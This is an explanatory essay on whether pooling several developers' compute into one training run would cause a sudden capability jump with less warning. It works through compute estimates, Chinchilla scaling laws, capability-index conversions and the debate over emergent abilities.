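# Would pooling AI compute into one training run cause a sudden capability jump with less warning?

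## What is the worry about pooling AI compute into one training run?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. To train a model, a developer repeatedly feeds it examples, compares its output with what it should have produced, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one such effort from start to finish, and it can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Its size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform during the run.

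In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Its average prediction error at the end is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan adds that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends.

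A pretrained model is a poor assistant until post-training makes it useful. Post-training relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. A developer with more compute can do more pretraining or more post-training.

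Several companies now train frontier models, the most capable models of their day, each on chips that it owns or rents. A pooled project would put the compute of several formerly separate AI developers under one program, usually directed by a state. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation to Congress. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, took such a project to have three features: the US government starts it, it consolidates private AI resources, and its spending on compute reaches a share of national income like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks.

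Companies can also pool compute without government involvement, by merging or, to a degree, by leasing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### The argument and the reply

The worry takes the form of an argument with four premises:

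1. A pooled project could carry out a training run far above the trend, with ten or more times the compute of any earlier model.
2. A run of that size would yield a capability jump, a gain over earlier models well above what the trend predicts.
3. The jump would skip intermediate models, meaning finished models whose capability lies between today's best and that of the large run.
4. Intermediate models are a main source of warning, because their tests, uses and failures show what is coming.

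It follows that a pooled run could produce dangerous abilities with less warning than if developers had trained their models separately. This conclusion doesn't assume that a pooled run would come with no warning at all.

Suppose a future model can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack. If developers reach that model by small steps, there will probably be an earlier one that gets halfway through such an attack and then fails, and testers, customers or victims will find out. If one project reaches it in one large step, that earlier model may never exist as a finished product.

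The premise that more compute makes better models is hardly disputed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises the record as one of consistent improvement with more compute, power and data. That doesn't establish that a pooled run would beat the trend, and how much a model improves with ten times the compute has to be measured. The claim that a jump would skip the intermediate models is weaker, because a project with many chips doesn't have to use them all at once. It could train a model with three times the record compute, study it for some months, and only then train one with ten times.

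Defenders of centralization think a single project would scale more slowly and carefully. They argue that companies hurry because each fears coming second, and that a project without domestic rivals could take more time. This reply is consistent with the first premise, because the worry is about what a pooled project would be able to do and the reply is about what it would choose to do. If both are right, the project's rules and its foreign competitors matter more than its stock of chips.

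### How large the run could be

Berg and Ho estimate the size of a pooled training run from the peak budgets of past US projects. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo-era spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. They assume that spending stays at the Apollo level for three years, that a fifth of it goes to costs other than hardware, and that the computing power a dollar buys rises by 30% a year. All the chips then work on a single run for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed and in a low-precision number format that doubles their output. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Berg and Ho put at around two years ahead of schedule.

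They also made an estimate from projected sales of the chip maker Nvidia. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit in such estimates) and a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between this and their other estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho describe a 10,000-fold increase over OpenAI's GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is right for the headline figure, while the lower estimate is about 5,700 times GPT-4, but the difference matters little.

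They argue that electricity would not be an obstacle for long. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but utilities had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government has legal powers to give such a project priority.

For comparison, the largest training run on public record as of September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. No developer has since disclosed a larger run, though larger runs may exist in private. For several models, developers publish so little that Epoch AI has to estimate training compute indirectly. A commenter from outside Anthropic guessed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the company's next large model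 might take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table compares these sizes. Its last column shows how long training compute would take to grow from Grok 4's level to each run's if it grew fivefold each year.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years of growth from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.04 | – |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 1.4 |
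| Apollo-scale spending for three years | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 240 | 3.4 |
| Berg and Ho's headline figure | 2 × 10²⁹ | 400 | 3.7 |

A run with many times the compute of Grok 4 can still be close to the trend. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. A run at that date with ten times Grok 4's compute would therefore only have brought the known record back to the trend. At the same growth rate, the record would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2028, so a project that got there at the end of 2027 would be one year ahead. Berg and Ho's estimate is two years because they use an earlier starting point and slower growth, about fourfold a year.

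The trend in record runs may not be the best baseline, though. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new marks for performance, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN notes that the total includes post-training. These models are strong because of better methods. If a pooled project applied the same methods to a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would use ten times the compute of Grok 4 but fifty times the compute of a model at Anthropic's 10²⁶ mark. Compared with the models people now test and use, the step could be much larger than the table suggests.

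### What pooling adds by itself

Much of the increase in Berg and Ho's estimate comes from three years of buying chips. They estimate that a project that only put existing compute under one organization would have four to five times as much as the largest single developer, and that this would move scaling forward by about a year.

Later figures point to a slightly smaller multiple. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together, these five leading developers had 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but not by enough to plausibly raise the multiple from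 3.5 to 10.

A government could draw on more compute than the AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the labs of Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. Much of the rest goes to other models, cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute, so a US project could look to domestic companies for most of it. But OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world total, so all the AI chips on Earth amounted to only seven to ten times what OpenAI already used.

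This reserve is shrinking relative to the leading companies' compute. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute, outgrow the rest by a third each year, and hold about 80% within five years. A government that pools compute later can therefore add proportionally less to what the leaders have.

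All of these multiples assume that the project divides its chips among jobs much as the companies do, but it could put nearly all of them into one run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. With Berg and Ho's assumptions of 100 days and 40% efficiency, the 6.1 million H100-equivalents of the five developers would yield about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 85 times Grok 4. OpenAI's chips alone would yield about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 24 times Grok 4. These figures are upper limits, because the chips are of several makes and in many places, and linking them for one run would be hard. Even so, a pooled project may not be the only one that could attempt a tenfold run. At least one company seems to have had enough chips for it by the end of 2025, though it had other uses for them.

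### Other uses for the same chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Experiments protect the investment in a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before committing to a long and costly run. Berg and Ho concede that more money can't easily speed up this preparation, and suspect that this is part of why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

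A pooled project might therefore spend most of its compute on experiments, and its largest run would be far smaller than its chips allow. It could still progress quickly. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if labour stays fixed and research compute rises by a factor of 3.5, algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for efficiency, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. A project could produce a capability jump this way without a record-sized run, and an observer who watched only the size of its training runs would miss it.

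The project could instead use its compute to serve users. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this as a way to slow AI progress. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. A pooled project that followed the same plan could advance slowly even if it owned more chips than anyone in history.

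### Measuring a jump in years

Every new frontier model improves on the last, so "jump" needs a definition that does not cover all of them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially higher than expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate. In 2007, for instance, the rating of the best chess programs rose at once by just over five years' worth of progress. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five.

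On this scale, pooling alone would be a discontinuity of about one year in training compute, and an Apollo-sized program would be one of about one to two years. These look small next to the chess programs when measured in years, but a year of growth in this field is a fivefold increase in compute. However, part of each year's gain in capability comes from better algorithms, and a project that buys or seizes chips in 2027 does not also get the algorithms of 2029. Two years of growth in compute should therefore produce less than two years of growth in capability.

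AI Impacts also asked whether more hardware could by itself cause a discontinuity in AI, and was doubtful. It argued that if extra hardware improved AI that much, developers would already be using as much as they could get, so a jump would require a sudden opportunity to use much more. In 2018 the group knew of no particular reason to expect such an opportunity. Pooling would create one, because a statute or a merger can put five companies' chips under one management much faster than anyone can build as many new ones. Researchers call the result an overhang, a stock of existing compute that no frontier model yet uses.

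## How much better does a model get with ten times the compute?

Researchers predict the effect of extra compute with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the one that much later work starts from. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test it. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and described the pretraining loss with one formula:

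L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many different words can sensibly follow a phrase such as "The next morning she". A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so their sum is the reducible part of the loss.

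### From the formula to a compute budget

A second, approximate formula, C ≈ 6ND, gives the training compute C in FLOP. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

A developer with a fixed budget therefore faces a trade-off, since a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace D in the first formula with C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and set the derivative to zero. The loss is lowest where

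αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger would help exactly as much as adding 1% more text. Together with C = 6ND, the condition fixes how both quantities grow with the budget:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the original formula shows that both penalties fall at the same rate. The law then has only one variable:

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K is a constant

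Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−γ), whatever the size of the run before.

This holds only if the developer splits the compute well between model size and training text. An earlier scaling law, from a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow roughly threefold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, so a project that split its compute badly could waste part of its advantage.

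### A worked example with the 2022 constants

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers have since corrected these estimates, but I use the originals as an example because they are still widely quoted. They give γ = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. A hundred times the compute removes about 51%, because the second tenfold increase removes 30% of what remains after the first.

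The table applies the law to a budget the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and to runs ten and a hundred times as large. It assumes that the whole budget goes to pretraining and that the developer splits it optimally.

| | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Training tokens | 120 trillion | 430 trillion | 1,520 trillion |
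| Reducible loss | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Total loss | 1.775 | 1.750 | 1.732 |

The total loss barely changes, because E makes up most of it. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same quantity more intuitively. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent. In the example, tenfold compute lowers perplexity from 5.90 to 5.75. It's hard to tell from such a number whether the new model is slightly or alarmingly better, so the loss needs to be translated into some other unit.

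The example also extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the law. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so no run in the fit can have used much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's budget is about ten thousand times that. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their data at larger scales, which the formula leaves out.

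### Newer estimates

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the published constants fit them poorly. This was partly because the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed.

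The corrected fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives γ = 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 34% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times removes about 56%. Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the total predicted loss from 1.864 to 1.848. The percentage is larger than in the first example, but the drop is smaller because more of the loss is irreducible in the corrected fit. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, about twice the predicted drop, so the percentages are more trustworthy than the totals.

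Work from 2026 supports the corrected exponent but does not make the extrapolation reliable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyses the reconstructed data and also gets an exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla formula. A neural network fitted the same data better than the formula did, but the two gave similar curves for the optimal use of compute. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) applies the same formula to newly trained models, along with a variant that raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power. In the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors on the most distant runs were about three to seven times as large as its errors inside the fitted range. A project planning a run ten times larger than any before would rely on this kind of distant prediction, though it could shorten the distance by fitting a law to its own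 recent models.

### Converting ten times the compute into months

At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes about 17 months (log 10/log 5 ≈ 1.43 years) to rise tenfold, so a run with ten times the compute would be about that far ahead of schedule. If the run had to fit in one data centre, it would be about 23 months ahead, because Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months.

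The lead in capability would be shorter, because extra chips do not bring better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve. This let them compare models that never took the same test.

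If compute grows fivefold a year and methods become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes log 10/log 30 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months of combined progress in compute and methods.

The same calculation can be done in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the score rises 9 or 10 points in eight months. The table also gives results for a run with a hundred times the compute, and for pooling five developers' chips, which would provide 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI has alone.

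| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss | Months of growth in compute | Months of total progress | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 17–20% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 times | 30–34% | 17 | 8 | 9–10 |
| 100 times | 51–56% | 34 | 16 | 19 |

By this measure, pooling alone advances capability by only about four months. An Apollo-sized project that was one to two years ahead in compute would be about six to eleven months ahead in capability.

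GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores just under 159. Four other models set new records between them. A tenfold run would cover slightly more than this distance in one step. A hundredfold run would cover the 19 points between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, a period in which nine record-setting models came out. This is a more useful measure than the model's loss for judging whether a pooled run would give less warning, because developers would otherwise have released and tested models like these along the way.

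More compute also lets models do longer tasks. Ho and colleagues related their scale to the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. By their formula, the time horizon would be about four times as long with ten times the compute, and about seventeen times as long with a hundred times. An informal forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, gives a factor of five for ten times the compute, but its data include some improvement in methods, so the effect of compute alone should be smaller.

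### How far to trust the conversion

The calculation uses effective compute, which treats compute and efficiency as interchangeable. Ho and colleagues build this assumption into their formula for capability, k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. In the formula, k measures how much extra compute helps and is the same at every scale. They acknowledge that better methods could also change k, which would make the benefit of extra compute depend on the size of the run, but they didn't have enough data to check.

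They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the methods and training data are the same, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average, k = 0.168, implies that tenfold compute adds 0.39 units on their scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points. This agrees with the 9 or 10 points above, but it is weak evidence because the sixfold estimate depends on the same k.

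In Epoch AI's more recent scores for these models, the gain from ten times the compute varies by model family. Llama 2-70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2-7B, and hence ten times the training compute, and it scores 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest model used fifty times the compute of the smallest and scores about 14 points higher, or 8 points per factor of ten. All of these models are weak by current standards.

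Estimates of efficiency growth from the three families range from 1 to 50 times a year. If methods did not improve, the whole trend would have to come from compute, and a tenfold run would be worth 17 months of progress, or 20 points. If methods improved fiftyfold a year, it would be worth five months, or 6 points. A tenfold run is therefore probably worth months rather than years of progress, but the eight-month estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

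The rate of 14 points a year may not last either. According to Epoch AI, the rate nearly doubled in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, argues that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025 and now moves faster. If the frontier speeds up because methods improve faster, a given amount of extra compute is equivalent to fewer months of progress.

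### What could make the gain smaller

A tenfold run needs several times as much training text. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 430 trillion tokens under the 2022 constants, up from 120 trillion for a run a tenth the size. It needs about 110 trillion under the corrected fit, up from 36 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on two other datasets, and took the pattern to hold as long as the model sees each text only once. A project that ran out of new text and repeated old text would not meet that condition.

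By the formula's rough estimate, a shortage of text would be a modest problem for a tenfold run but a serious one for a hundredfold run. Suppose a project can find only the 120 trillion tokens used in the smaller run and puts all its extra compute into a larger model. With the 2022 constants, the penalty for limited text stays at 0.047, and only the penalty for limited size falls. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 25%, about as much as a sixfold increase would with plenty of text. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 36%, equal to an ordinary increase of about eighteenfold. Further increases would add little, since even an infinitely large model would cut the reducible loss by only 45%.

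In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that bottlenecks in the supply of compute, power and data could probably be overcome if scaling continued on trend to 2030. This is less reassuring for a pooled project, which would need the data sooner.

Developers also depart from the optimal split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text so that it will be cheap to run. A pooled project that planned to serve many users would probably do the same and give up some of the reduction in loss. One that wanted the strongest possible model for a few users could stay closer to the optimum.

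Post-training could be a larger obstacle. Epoch AI notes that pretraining once accounted for 90–99% of training compute, but developers now rely much more on other sources of improvement, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that models generate). Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from a run with a hundred times the compute, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

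A pooled project could have ten times the chips without having ten times as many good tasks for a model to practise on or reliable ways to grade its answers. If the project scaled only pretraining, the slower trend among non-reasoning models (6 ECI points a year) might be a better guide. At that rate, eight months of progress would add about 4 points instead of 9 or 10. This estimate is rough because a stronger pretrained model may also learn more from the same post-training.

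### What could make the gain larger

The conversion assumes the project uses the same methods as everyone else. Pooling could change that, because a merged organisation would have access to several companies' private research. If the combined methods were twice as efficient as any one developer's, a run with ten times the compute would have twenty times the effective compute. That is equivalent to almost 11 months, or about 12 ECI points. Nobody knows how much the companies' private research overlaps. If they have found much the same improvements, combining them would add little.

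Better training methods could also increase how much models gain from extra compute. With a larger exponent in the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute improves a model more, and Hoffmann and colleagues named larger exponents as a goal for future training methods. But a method that only halves the compute needed at every scale helps all models equally, so the proportional gain from extra compute stays the same.

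The starting point matters even more. For a project using the methods of Anthropic's 2026 models, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be a fiftyfold increase in compute rather than a tenfold one. By the same conversion, that equals about 14 months, or 16 ECI points.

A project could also save up improvements and use them together. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, suggests that OpenAI did something like this in 2026, when two years of research reached its models at about the same time as larger training runs. OpenAI's loss then began to fall about seven times as fast as before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Similarly, if a pooled project paused releases while it prepared one large run, its new model would differ from the last public one by both the extra compute and all the improvements made during the pause.

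## Can abilities appear suddenly while average performance improves smoothly?

A gain of 9 or 10 ECI points is an average over many benchmarks, and pretraining loss is an average over every token in a body of text, so neither shows what happens to a single skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is something like the answer to a sum, which a model can predict well only if it can do arithmetic. If learning arithmetic raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer from 10% to 90%, its loss on each of those tokens falls by 2.2. Its average loss falls by only about 0.00002, which is roughly a thousandth of the drop the Chinchilla law predicts for a tenfold run and too small to notice on a chart of the loss.

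A model learns many skills, so its average performance could improve smoothly even if it learned each skill suddenly. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether models do learn skills suddenly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. They added that such an ability can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted published test scores against training compute for several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. In dozens of cases, scores stayed close to chance up to a certain amount of compute and then rose sharply.

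GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

The closest example to a pooled project comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind. Raising PaLM's training compute from 3 × 10²³ FLOP to roughly ten times as much lifted its score well above chance, with no major change of architecture. That increase was about as large as the one a pooled project might make, although it started from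 less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

Results from small models could also mislead researchers about which methods work. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP worse but improved those trained with 10²³, so a developer who tried it only on small models would have dropped it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two strict scoring methods. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

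Their explanation is a short piece of mathematics. Let ℓ be a model's loss on each token of the correct answer. The probability that it gets one token right is

p = exp(−ℓ)

If the answer has L tokens, and mistakes are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

p^L = exp(−Lℓ)

and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). As ℓ falls smoothly, the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly too. The probability of a perfect answer behaves differently when L is large. It stays near zero until ℓ is down to about 1/L, and then climbs quickly.

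Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on the GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they measured how far each of the same answers was from the correct one, larger models were steadily better. They then added more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. A test with 100 questions is too short to measure a success rate of one in a thousand. They also used a strict score to make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps.

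Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the official score was still at chance. They thought this left the question open, because the improvement in loss could not be used to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

### What strict scoring means for a long task

Strict scoring is often appropriate because people need the whole task done correctly. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A test that grades single steps would show a gain of only nine percentage points, even though the model had gone from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

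The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of ten times the compute. If s is today's success rate and the extra compute cuts ℓ to a fraction k of its current value, the new success rate is s^k, whatever the number of steps. If ℓ falls as fast as the reducible part of the pretraining loss, k is between 0.66 and 0.70. But Ho and colleagues' formula implies that a model with ten times the compute can do tasks about four times as long at the same success rate, which would require k to be about 0.25.

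| Success rate today | With ten times the compute, if k is 0.66–0.70 | With ten times the compute, if k is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4–5% | 32% |
| 12% | 23–25% | 59% |
| 50% | 62–63% | 84% |

The last column is probably the better guide to practical tasks, because it is based on how finished models perform rather than on pretraining alone. By that estimate, if today's best model completes a task once in a hundred tries, a model from a run ten times as large would complete it about a third of the time. Neither column accounts for a model's ability to notice and fix its mistakes. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a forum post, describes models that make serious errors on long projects but still finish, because they can see what isn't working and try again. This helps most on tasks whose results are easy to check.

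*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows smooth improvement instead of a jump. For warning, it matters more whether anyone applies the finer measure in time. The evidence from GPT-3 shows that a weaker model can show early signs of an ability, but testers have to grade partial progress or run thousands of attempts to detect them.

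### Skills plotted against loss

A small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss rather than model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, whatever their size.

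On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school maths problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The same threshold appeared when the researchers replaced strict scoring of the two exam benchmarks with the probability of the correct answer, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain it. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. But a forecaster with data only from before the threshold would wrongly predict no progress.

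A stricter threshold exists in theory. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the idea that emergence is a mirage.

Smooth improvement may be less common than the averages suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered widely or suddenly improved. The pattern for a task could also change with experimental details. Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different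 number of answer choices. Some of this irregularity is surely noise from small models and small tests, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better technique may remove it.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports that better metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it, and that loss tracks capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A pooled project would have trouble meeting that condition. If it merged several companies' private datasets, its model would differ from every earlier one in data as well as compute, and the old relation between loss and capability might no longer hold.

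### Training the same model many times

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on longer ones. They used 200 seeds for each size, and at many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had mastered longer sums and those that had not.

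The share of successful training runs rose gradually as the models got larger. But a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and would then report a sudden jump. With other random seeds, performance rose in an almost straight line as model size increased.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, reset part of it to random values, and trained it again with 80 different seeds on text that was 10% exam questions. Some runs scored near 0% on MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 runs of a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam answers instead of accuracy.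 But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

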